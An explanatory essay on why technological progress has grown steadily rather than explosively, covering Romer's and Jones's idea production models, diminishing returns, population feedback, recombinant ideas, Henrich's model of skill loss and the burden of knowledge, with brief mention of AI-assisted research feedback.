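# Why human technological progress does not explode: deaths, slow communication and diminishing returns

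## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Technological progress is the growth of useful knowledge, which gives us better crops, engines, drugs and methods of calculation. It partly feeds itself, because people use what they already know to find out more. A sharper microscope or a faster computer helps with further research as well as ordinary work. So we might expect progress to explode, with each advance shortening the wait for the next.

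The richest economies have not had explosive growth in about 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) shows that inflation-adjusted income per person in the United States rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. This is a nearly 17-fold rise, but the average growth rate stayed close to 2 percent a year.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a passage in which Jones lists inventions such as electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these also took over some of the work of research through better instruments and equipment, which should make progress speed up. Yet none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. The blog's author, who is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken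 all these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent.

### The idea stock and nonrivalry

The *idea stock* of a society or a field is its useful knowledge, which economists write as A. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure the stock roughly, by the productivity it makes possible, meaning how much people produce from given amounts of labour and equipment. US output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to a residual, which is what remains after accounting for equipment and for changes in the workforce such as more schooling. The residual, once nicknamed the "measure of our ignorance", includes new ideas but also anything else that affects productivity, such as how well an economy matches workers and machines to firms.

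Ideas matter so much for growth because they are *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not reduce anybody else's. Most goods are rival. If one driver takes a parking space, another driver cannot have it. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The salts are rival, so somebody has to buy them for each child, but the recipe, once found, can save any number of children.

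Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this property, and later shared a Nobel prize for it. He imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive as a result, the two factories would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs, an example of what economists call increasing returns to scale.

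Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. A new computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could help every office worker in the world. Ideas also cross borders, which is one reason Luxembourg need not be poorer than Germany just because it has fewer people to come up with them.

Patents, secrecy and copy protection can keep people from using a nonrival idea, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing. Romer treats this as a separate property, *excludability*. He needs it in his theory because a firm that could not keep any of the gain from a design would have little reason to pay for one.

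This makes the steady 2 percent growth rate harder to explain. More people means more researchers, and everyone can use what each of them finds. In Romer's original model, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, so a growing number should produce a rising one. The number of researchers has grown a great deal, but the growth rate has not risen.

### Levels and growth rates

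A *level* is how much of something there is at a given time, such as an income of $50,000. A *growth rate* is the proportional change in that level over a period, such as 2 percent a year. People often confuse the two when they argue about whether progress is speeding up. At 2 percent, an income of $3,000 rises by $60 in a year and an income of $50,000 rises by $1,000. The second gain is more than sixteen times as large as the first, although the growth rate is the same. So progress builds on earlier progress even when the growth rate is constant, and at 2 percent the level doubles about every 35 years. The puzzle is why the growth rate itself has not risen.

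A single invention can permanently raise the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose income grows 2 percent a year, and a new machine that makes everyone 10 percent more productive takes five years to spread. Growth rises to about 4 percent during those five years and then returns to 2. Income stays 10 percent above the path it would have followed without the machine. The growth rate would rise permanently only if the invention made all later progress faster, or if other inventions of the same size kept arriving more often than before.

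### Slowing, exponential and explosive growth

A simple equation covers the main possibilities. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is the amount added to the stock per unit of time, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the existing stock helps or hinders further additions. If r is below 1, doubling the stock less than doubles the addition, so the growth rate falls as the stock grows, which is *slowing growth*. If r equals 1, the addition also doubles and the growth rate is constant, which is *exponential growth*. If r is above 1, the addition more than doubles and the growth rate keeps rising, which is *explosive growth*.

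The table starts all three from a stock of 100 that is growing, at that moment, at 2 percent a year.

| Year | Slowing (r = ½) | Exponential (r = 1) | Explosive (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 121 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 156 | 165 | 200 |
| 40 | 196 | 223 | 500 |
| 49 | 222 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 225 | 272 | infinite |
| Growth rate in year 40 | 1.4% | 2% | 10% |

The columns are nearly the same after ten years, so we can learn very little from a short run of data about which kind of growth is under way. Although growth slows in the first column, the total still more than doubles in fifty years and has no ceiling.

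The last column includes infinity, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such a model usually expect it to fit for a while and then break down as some limit it leaves out takes over. A rising growth rate also doesn't always lead to infinity at a finite date. If the yearly addition is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate rises forever but the stock is finite at every date.

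The equation holds everything except the idea stock fixed, including the number of researchers, but in the real economy that number has grown exponentially. Steady growth of 2 percent is therefore not evidence that r equals 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that put the number corresponding to r well below 1. If those estimates are right, the feedback from knowledge to knowledge belongs in the slowing column, and an ever larger research effort has been holding growth up. There has been no *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning a growth rate that rises without any increase in outside inputs such as people or computing power.

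### Steady only recently

The claim that progress does not explode holds for the last century and a half but not for the last thousand years. According to Jones, income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by about 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006. A growth rate that rises like this fits the definition of explosive growth, even though the numbers never came near those in the last rows of the table.

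Recent growth has also been only roughly steady. US growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, with a fast stretch from 1950 to 1973 and a slow one after it. These changes are small compared with the earlier rise in growth rates, but too large to treat 2 percent as a constant. A good explanation has to cover both the long period in which growth rates rose and the short one in which they levelled off, so it cannot imply that progress could never accelerate.

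### Four limits on the feedback

Growth economists summarise the feedback in an *idea production function*, an equation that calculates the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Four things could weaken the feedback, though not all in the same way.

**Contributions add up imperfectly.** Twice as many researchers working at one time will usually find less than twice as many new ideas, because they repeat and obstruct each other's work. Economists express this *duplication effect* with an exponent λ (lambda) on the number of researchers. With λ at 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow of ideas; with λ at ½, it raises the flow by only 41 percent. Another limit is a *weak link*, an essential task that limits total output however well people do the other tasks. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because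 rubber seals turned brittle in the cold. Research has weak links too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computer users now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute, such as which matrix to invert.

**Skilled people die, and others must replace them.** The skill of using a design belongs to a particular person, so it is not nonrival as the design is. Romer's example is the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die, while any theorem or blueprint they wrote down remains. The loss is worst for *tacit knowledge*, skill that people cannot fully write down and that passes mainly through practice and contact. A whole society can lose an idea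 this way and have to rediscover it, as happened with Roman concrete.

However, deaths alone may not explain why growth is steady. If researchers add 5 percent to the idea stock each year and deaths remove 3 percent, the stock still grows exponentially, at 2 percent a year. A constant rate of loss can explain why growth is slow, but if the 5 percent were rising, net growth would rise too. To prevent that, losses would have to take a growing share of the stock as knowledge accumulates. They might, if each newcomer has more to learn than the last before reaching the frontier of a field, which economists call the *burden of knowledge*.

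**Knowledge passes slowly between people.** Nonrivalry means that everyone could use an idea at once, and copying a blueprint takes only minutes. But people first have to hear that the idea exists, understand it and learn to work from it, and its owner may be trying to keep it secret. These delays lengthen the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round a feedback loop. Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound must cross the gap before the next round can begin. He proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the quantity can never become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain from each round. Growth could still accelerate enormously, so slow communication rules out the most extreme kind of explosion but cannot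 by itself hold growth at 2 percent.

**Further ideas get harder to find.** Researchers may make the easier discoveries first and leave the harder ones for later. The number β (beta) measures these *diminishing returns to ideas*. If β is 1, each doubling of the idea stock halves the proportional progress that the same group of researchers makes per year; if β is 0, their proportional progress stays the same. Diminishing returns depend on how much earlier researchers have already found, unlike duplication, which depends on how many people are searching at the same time. Because this limit tightens as knowledge grows, it is a natural candidate for what cancels the feedback. But growth would then be steady only because research effort happened to expand fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and that coincidence would itself need explaining. β also need not stay constant. Jones compares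 research to a diamond mine, where rich veins can lie among poor ones and the diamonds may one day run out.

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI accounting for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Whether such a feedback loop could keep accelerating without more people or more computing power depends on which of the four limits on human researchers also apply to software.

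## Growth models: when new knowledge speeds up discovery

Romer's model of 1990 puts the feedback from knowledge to knowledge into one short equation. Because ideas are nonrival, every researcher can draw on the whole idea stock, and Romer assumed that a researcher's output rises in proportion to it. An engineer today and an engineer a century ago may have spent equally long in school, but today's engineer comes up with more new designs, because other people have solved so many design problems in the meantime. Adding up all the researchers gives

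dA/dt = δLA

where A is the idea stock, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is δL. The idea stock has dropped out. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, the same 1,000 will go on producing 2 percent a year forever.

Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model is "more like an assumption than a result", because it depends on researchers' productivity rising in proportion to the stock of knowledge, A. If a larger stock helped researchers less than proportionally, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing, where their productivity would still rise in proportion to A, and growth would slow. He chose proportionality partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running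 out.

### Jones's objection

If the growth rate is δL, doubling the number of researchers, L, doubles the growth rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. By Romer's equation, growth of 2 percent a year should have risen to 46 percent by now, but it is still around 2 percent or a little lower.

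Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, turned this into a general test. US growth rates show no large, lasting changes, so the factors that determine growth in a model must not have had such changes either, or their changes must have cancelled out. He argued that many models of the time fail this test, including those in which research drives growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, published the same year, Jones proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, not on its size.

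Alwyn Young gave a different answer in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1995). He pointed out that a larger market can support more kinds of product, such as more types of contraceptive, and that each kind needs its own research. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps a research team of the same size and improves at the same rate. The extra researchers give consumers more choice, but not faster growth. If this is right, we can't tell from national totals whether ideas are getting harder to find, and we have to look at single products. Bloom and colleagues did, and found research productivity falling there too, which favours Jones's answer over Young's.

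### Jones's equation

Jones kept Romer's researchers and idea stock but gave each an exponent:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

As before, δ is a researcher's productivity, apart from the effects of the other two terms. The exponent λ measures the duplication effect, and β measures diminishing returns to ideas.

The exponent 1 − β on the last term measures the net effect of existing knowledge on the search for more. Existing knowledge helps researchers, but the discoveries that remain get harder to make. When β is large, tools such as computers and microscopes may still help, but not enough to make up for the greater difficulty.

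The table gives the effect of doubling the idea stock while keeping the same researchers.

| β | Amount added per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | doubles | stays the same |
| ½ | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | stays the same | halves |
| 3 | falls to a quarter | falls to an eighth |

When β is ½, each generation of researchers makes more discoveries than the one before it, but growth still slows. The last column shows whether growth is steady or explosive. People who cite the number of new discoveries as proof that research isn't getting harder are looking at the middle column instead.

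Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, finds that data for the whole US economy fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1. Estimates for single technologies range from 0.2 to around 7, so the examples below, which use 3 and 1, illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

### Steady growth with more and more researchers

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

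g = δ L^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, the number of researchers must grow by 6 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 2 percent a year. After a century, there would be about 400 times as many researchers, and the stock of ideas would be about 7.4 times as large.

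In Jones's equation, the growth rate of ideas adjusts by itself until the difficulty of finding new ones rises as fast as research effort. Suppose the number of researchers grows at 6 percent a year and ideas are growing at 4 percent. The difficulty, A^β, then rises at 12 percent a year, twice as fast as research effort, so the growth of ideas slows. If ideas are growing at only 1 percent, the difficulty rises at 3 percent a year, more slowly than research effort, and growth picks up. In both cases growth moves toward 2 percent, the rate at which difficulty and research effort both rise at 6 percent a year.

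How quickly growth returns to its steady rate depends on β. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, and their number then went back to growing at 6 percent a year, productivity growth would jump from 2 to 4 percent. By Jones's formula, it would be halfway back, at 3 percent, in about seven years. The extra research would leave the economy permanently 26 percent more productive than it would have been, but growing no faster. In a field with a β of 0.2 and the same steady rate of 2 percent, growth would take about a century to get halfway back, so the temporary increase could look permanent to everyone alive at the time.

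The formula explains why growth did not explode better than it explains why US growth stayed so close to 2 percent. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant number of researchers is roughly the world total, which in the very long run can't grow faster than the population. If population grew at 1 percent a year, the formula would give idea growth of only a third of a percent. Jones accepts this. By his accounting, population growth supplied only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better match of people and equipment to jobs, and a rising share of people in research around the world. None of these can go on forever; the share of people who do research, for example, can't exceed 100 percent. On this reading, the US economy has spent decades growing well above its long-run rate.

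### Slowing growth with the same number of researchers

If L is fixed, the top of the fraction stays constant while the bottom grows at rate βg. The growth rate therefore shrinks at rate βg:

dg/dt = −βg²

This is easier to follow upside down. If g falls in this way, then 1/g rises by β every year. Starting from a growth rate g₀, after t years we have 1/g = 1/g₀ + βt, or

g = g₀/(1 + βg₀t)

If growth starts at 2 percent and β is 3, 1/g rises from 50 to 350 over a century, so growth falls to just under 0.3 percent. The table compares this with what it would take to hold growth at 2 percent.

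| Year | Growth rate, fixed researchers | Idea stock, fixed researchers | Idea stock at steady 2% | Researchers needed for steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 0.8% | 136 | 165 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 159 | 272 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 191 | 739 | 403,000 |

The stock of knowledge keeps growing without limit, and after a thousand years it would be nearly four times its original size. But the 1,000 researchers who previously doubled it every 35 years would need more than a century to double it once.

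Jones thinks it unlikely that better researchers could take the place of more researchers. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Twenty years of education then makes a researcher more than twice as productive as someone with none. But the next generation, after its own twenty years, is no more productive than the last, because skills, unlike designs, die with the people who have them. For the quality of researchers to grow exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much education as other children's parents would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and there is essentially no evidence for that.

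This is why Jones's theory traces growth back to population. Exponential growth without outside help requires something that grows in proportion to its own size. Romer assumed that ideas do. Jones objects that ideas don't have to grow this way, whereas living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food, a colony growing at that rate would match the mass of the earth in two days.

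### When ideas bring in more researchers

So far the number of researchers has either stayed fixed or grown for reasons of its own. But better technology can also supply researchers, since better farming feeds more people and some of them will make discoveries. This is *population feedback*. To put it in the equation, suppose that L rises as A^θ, so that 1 percent more ideas bring θ (theta) percent more researchers. Substituting this for L gives

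dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − β + λθ)

Growth is explosive when the exponent is above 1, which happens when λθ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the exponent as the sum of the strengths of two routes by which knowledge feeds back on discovery. The direct route, from old ideas to new ones, has strength 1 − β. The route through people has strength λθ, the product of the strengths of its two steps, from ideas to researchers and from researchers to new ideas. Any other route by which knowledge increases research effort, such as greater wealth paying for more laboratories, would add another term.

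If λ is 1 and β is 3, as before, each doubling of the idea stock makes proportional progress eight times as hard. If θ is 2, the doubling also brings four times as many researchers, so the growth rate halves. If θ is 3, it brings eight times as many, and the growth rate stays the same. If θ is 4, it brings sixteen times as many, and the growth rate doubles. The exponent in this last case is 2, as in the explosive column of the earlier table, where the stock doubles in 25 years and reaches infinity in 50.

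Suppose the feedback stops in year 25, when growth has reached 4 percent, and the number of researchers then stays constant. The formula for fixed researchers gives growth of 1 percent in year 50, when growth would otherwise have become infinite. If the number of researchers instead keeps rising by 6 percent a year, growth falls back towards 2 percent. Diminishing returns applied throughout, but until year 25 the number of researchers grew fast enough to outweigh them. Once new ideas no longer add researchers, the exponent in the same equation drops from 2 to −2, and growth slows.

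When the researchers are people, the feedback must eventually stop. If ideas grow at 4 percent a year and θ is 4, the number of researchers must grow at 16 percent a year, which no birth rate can sustain. Once births reach their biological maximum, population can at best grow exponentially, and the growth rate settles at λn/β. The feedback can also end much earlier if people spend higher incomes on something other than larger families.

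Feedback of this kind may have operated for most of human history. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size. Ord also applies the equation to AI researchers. On a fixed stock of computers, their effective number rises in proportion to the efficiency of their software, so θ equals 1.

### Combining ideas

One objection is that new ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalwork and a wine press. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats Edison's account of how he thought of home electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing idea of a network that piped gas to houses.

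A hundred ideas can be paired in 4,950 ways and two hundred in 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. If researchers found new ideas in proportion to the number of pairs, the yearly addition would rise as A², where A is the number of existing ideas, and growth would be explosive even if the number of researchers stayed the same. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ recipes, and each new ingredient doubles their number. Romer observed that a children's chemistry set allows more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe.

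In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model on this process, which he compared to an agricultural research station crossing existing plants to get new varieties. He concluded that growth is limited less by our ability to think of new combinations than by our ability to turn them into something usable. Suppose a country's laboratories can try out 2,000 pairs a year. Having 19,900 pairs to try instead of 4,950 would give them about ten years of work instead of two and a half, but they would still try only 2,000 a year.

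This answers the objection as long as testing is slow. It also makes the combinations almost irrelevant, since the growth rate then depends on the capacity to test, not the length of the queue. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found this "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" and looked for a model in which combinations matter more. He also recounts that when Romer presented his calculations, the economist George Akerlof reportedly agreed that the number of combinations is huge but asked whether most of them aren't like chicken ice cream.

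### How rare the good combinations are

Jones's model assumes that each recipe has a productivity drawn at random, independently of the others, and that people use only the best recipe found so far, so a new recipe matters only if it beats all the earlier ones. After 100 recipes, the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1 in 101, since each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best. In a stable climate, the chance of a record high temperature on any given day likewise falls as the years of measurements accumulate.

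For the pairs above, testing the first 4,950 will produce a new best about nine times on average. Testing the 14,950 pairs added by a second hundred ideas will produce a new best only about 1.4 more times. Doubling the number of ideas therefore gives four times as many pairs but only about 15 percent more new bests.

How much progress each success brings depends on how quickly recipes become rarer as they get better, which is described by the *tail* of the distribution. Human height has a thin tail, so extreme heights are very rare and the tallest person is only slightly taller than the second tallest. Personal wealth has a thick tail, so the richest person may have twice as much as the second richest. The table shows the implications for a standard distribution of each type, the exponential (thin) and the Pareto (thick).

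| How many recipes people test | Thin tail | Thick tail |
|---|---|---|
| The same number each year | slowing growth | slowing growth |
| A number that grows exponentially | slowing growth | exponential growth |
| All recipes from an exponentially growing list of ingredients | exponential growth | explosive growth |

The middle row with a thick tail is an earlier model by Samuel Kortum. Its growth rate is the growth rate of testing divided by a number that measures how fast good ideas thin out. This is λn/β with λ = 1, so a field has a high β if its best remaining ideas are only a little better than what people already use.

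Jones's own proposal is the thin-tailed case in the bottom row. The number of recipes explodes, but good ones become rarer at a pace that offsets this, leaving ordinary exponential growth. The list of ingredients must still grow exponentially, and in the model it does so only because the number of researchers does, so growth still depends on people even when ideas come from combining ingredients.

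The model's weak point is how much testing it assumes. A hundred ingredients make about 10³⁰ recipes, too many to try one at a time. The model therefore makes sense only if researchers can rule out nearly all of them without a trial, as a cook can rule out chicken ice cream. If instead each researcher tests a fixed number of recipes a year, as in the example of the 2,000 pairs, the middle row applies, and a thin tail means that growth slows even if the number of researchers grows exponentially. If people could assess every combination and the tail were thick, growth would be explosive, as in the bottom right cell. To predict growth, we therefore need to know how many combinations people can assess and how rare the good ones are, as well as how many exist.

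Kortum's model implies a constant number of valuable new ideas each year, each a large step, while Jones's implies a rising number of small steps. Jones reports that yearly counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which supports his model. However, Bloom and colleagues note that patent counts for most of the twentieth century fit a constant flow, which partly led Kortum to his model. Patent counts also depend on what firms choose to patent, so they are fairly weak evidence for choosing between the two models.

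### What depends on the form of the equation

Jones's equation uses a *power law*, with constant exponents, mostly because power laws are easy to work with. Only some of the results above would hold under a different equation.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever proportional progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. The formula g₀/(1 + βg₀t) also assumes that β stays constant as the stock of knowledge grows. If the difficulty levelled off, growth would settle at a positive rate instead of falling towards zero. If β rose over time, growth would drift downwards even while the number of researchers grew steadily.

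The condition for explosive growth, λθ greater than β, is also more secure than the prediction that the stock becomes infinite in a finite time. When the exponent is 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12½, the next just over 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With any power law, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In Ord's counterexample, the yearly addition is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, and the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so the stock never reaches infinity.

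Cunningham and colleagues allow the exponents to vary, and they point out that growth may be self-sustaining only for a while. The condition then applies to one moment at a time. A field could meet it, speed up through several doublings, and later fail it when a scarce input began to hold research back.

Whether an economy approaches steady growth smoothly depends on the details of the model. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, studied a model with discrete periods in which part of the knowledge stock becomes obsolete each period. If existing knowledge hinders discovery strongly enough, a large stock can make new ideas too scarce to replace what becomes obsolete. The stock then shrinks, discovery becomes easier again, and the stock rises past its steady level. This produces a cycle of high and low innovation instead of steady growth.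 They chose the parameters for these cycles to stress-test the theory and did not estimate them from data, so the result shows only that such cycles are mathematically possible.

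## Models of lost, relearned and shared knowledge

In Charles Jones's growth equation, an idea is never lost once somebody has found it, and every researcher can use it immediately. But people take their skills with them when they die or retire, and newcomers need years to learn those skills, often imperfectly. Anthropologists and economists have built several models of these losses and delays. The models differ on how much a larger population helps, and on whether the losses permanently slow progress or only delay it.

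### Copying the most skilled person

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how a skill improves or decays as each generation learns it from the last. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost many of their tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, because learners see only what the expert does and have to guess the rest. A few are better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation tries to copy the best of these.

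Suppose the best net-maker scores 100 and a group of learners copies them. The learners' most common score is 100 minus a, the copying loss, and b sets how widely their scores vary. If a is 7 and b is 1, the average learner scores 93.6, and only about one in 1,100 scores above 100. In a group of 100 learners, the best will score about 98.2, so the next generation has a worse net-maker to copy and the skill keeps declining. In a group of 5,000, the best will score about 102.1, and the skill keeps improving.

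Henrich assumed that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. With this distribution, the best of N people is on average b ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners who copy that person end up, on average, a − 0.577b below them. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

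The skill improves if the right-hand side is positive, which requires more learners than the critical population

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

The critical population is about 620 learners if a/b is 7 and about 4,550 if a/b is 9. The table gives the change in mean skill per generation, in units of b.

| Learners | Easier skill (a/b = 7) | Harder skill (a/b = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 620 | 0 | −2.0 |
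| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,550 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

A population that shrinks from 20,000 learners to 1,000 will therefore keep improving the easier skill but lose the harder one. Below the critical population, a gifted person may rediscover a lost technique, but too few people try to learn it for anyone to copy it well, and it disappears again.

N is the number of people who can learn from the same experts, so people in small villages can keep up a difficult skill if they often meet people from other villages. More variation in the quality of copies also helps, even though it means more bad ones, because the next generation copies only the best one.

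### Objections to Henrich's assumptions

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) discusses Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the result may depend on the Gumbel distribution. Henrich had found the same pattern with a logistic distribution, but exceptional scores become rarer at about the same rate in both. They are much rarer in a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve. With a normal distribution that has the same average loss and standard deviation as the easier skill above, the critical population is roughly two million instead of 620. There is still a threshold, but its size depends heavily on how often learners greatly outdo their fellow learners. Henrich did not measure a or b for any real skill, and hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment.

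A more serious objection is that people may not copy the most skilled person, as Henrich's model assumes. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) cites field studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. In its simulations, population size had no effect on skill if everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour. If people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Henrich had defended his assumption as cautious, since a group that loses skills even when everyone copies the best would surely lose them if people chose worse. That is a good argument that small groups can lose skills, but it doesn't show that larger groups would keep them.

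Henrich also worked out a mixed case in which some learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. He found that this slows the change in skill but leaves the critical population the same. However, his formula implies that children lose no skill when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the critical population applies roughly to the number of learners who copy the best person, because nearly all of the next generation's best performers come from that group. If only one learner in five copies the best person, the easier skill needs about 3,100 learners instead of 620.

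The model also has to connect skill to the complexity of tools. Henrich calls a technique complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) instead used Herbert Simon's definition, in which complexity depends on how the parts of a thing affect each other. They found that population size mattered much less under this definition.

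Groups also do not have to give up a technique when their skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine people who catch 100 fish a day with nets, lose some of their members to disease, and then catch only 90. They might switch to simpler hand lines, but they could also practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch, especially as there are fewer people to feed. Vegvari and Foley (2014) point out in *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture* that people may even drop a skill because it is no longer worth learning. The disappearance of a tool therefore does not prove that people had lost the ability to make it.

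### Replacing experts

Even if learners copied perfectly, somebody would have to train them. If careers last 40 years and experts' ages are evenly spread, 2.5 percent of a field's experts retire each year. A field with 1,000 experts then needs 25 new ones a year to stay the same size. At any time, 200 people are in training if training takes eight years, and 400 if it takes sixteen.

A field that trains too few people to replace those who leave can shrink without dying out. If a field of 1,000 experts with 40-year careers trains 20 new experts a year instead of 25, it shrinks to 800 and stays there. If it trains nobody, it loses half its experts in 20 years and all of them in 40. To grow by 6 percent a year while 2.5 percent of its experts leave, it must add newcomers equal to 8.5 percent of its size each year.

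### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008; a different economist from Charles Jones) argues that researchers must learn existing knowledge before they can build on it, and that they have more to learn as knowledge grows. They can respond by studying for longer, which costs more and leaves less time for research, or by learning a smaller part of the field, which means they need colleagues for the rest. Ted Hoff, for example, had the initial idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

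In Benjamin Jones's model, the knowledge behind a technology forms a circle. For aircraft, the circle includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Each inventor chooses how much of the circle to learn. Inventors who know more have ideas more often, but a team can carry out an idea only if its members together know the whole circle. If each inventor knows a third of the circle, they work in teams of three.

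People in the model spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so they learn more as incomes grow. Their expertise still narrows if the field's knowledge grows faster than the amount they learn. Suppose incomes double and people learn twice as much, but the field now contains four times as much knowledge. Each inventor then covers a quarter of the field instead of half, and teams grow from two people to four. Jones argues that it is hard to explain why people would study longer and also know a smaller part of their field unless there is more to learn.

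The model also predicts that fields with more to learn will have narrower specialists and larger teams, but not longer training. Fewer people would enter a field that required a more expensive education for the same income. Those who did would face less competition and earn more, until the field was as attractive as any other.

Long-run growth is still λn/β, as in Charles Jones's equation, but narrowing expertise raises β. Suppose each doubling of the idea stock halves the share of a field that one researcher knows, and halving that share halves the number of ideas the researcher has. This adds 1 to β. If β would otherwise be 2 and the number of researchers grows by 6 percent a year, long-run growth is 2 percent a year instead of 3.

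So β can be high even if plenty of good ideas remain, because each researcher is equipped to find fewer of them. If that is the reason, better teaching could help, and so could a new theory that replaces many facts with a simpler explanation. Both would help less if good ideas were running out. National growth figures can't distinguish between these two causes, since either would raise β.

Benjamin Jones treats education mainly as an expense, but notes that growth slows further if education also takes time. A researcher who finishes training at 23 and works until 65 has 42 years for research. One who finishes at 31 has 34 years, or 19 percent less. The field must then also replace about 2.9 percent of its experts each year instead of 2.4 percent.

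### When learning takes all the time there is

In Benjamin Jones's model, researchers can always specialise further, so the burden of knowledge slows progress but never stops it. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, looked at what happens if everyone has to learn everything. He began with Henrich's model, where a large enough group gains the same amount of skill every generation without limit, and made the copying loss grow with the amount there is to learn. If the loss is c times the mean skill, skill stops rising at

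ceiling = b(0.577 + ln N)/c

The ceiling depends on N only through its logarithm, so extra people raise it very little. Going from a thousand learners to a million doesn't quite double it.

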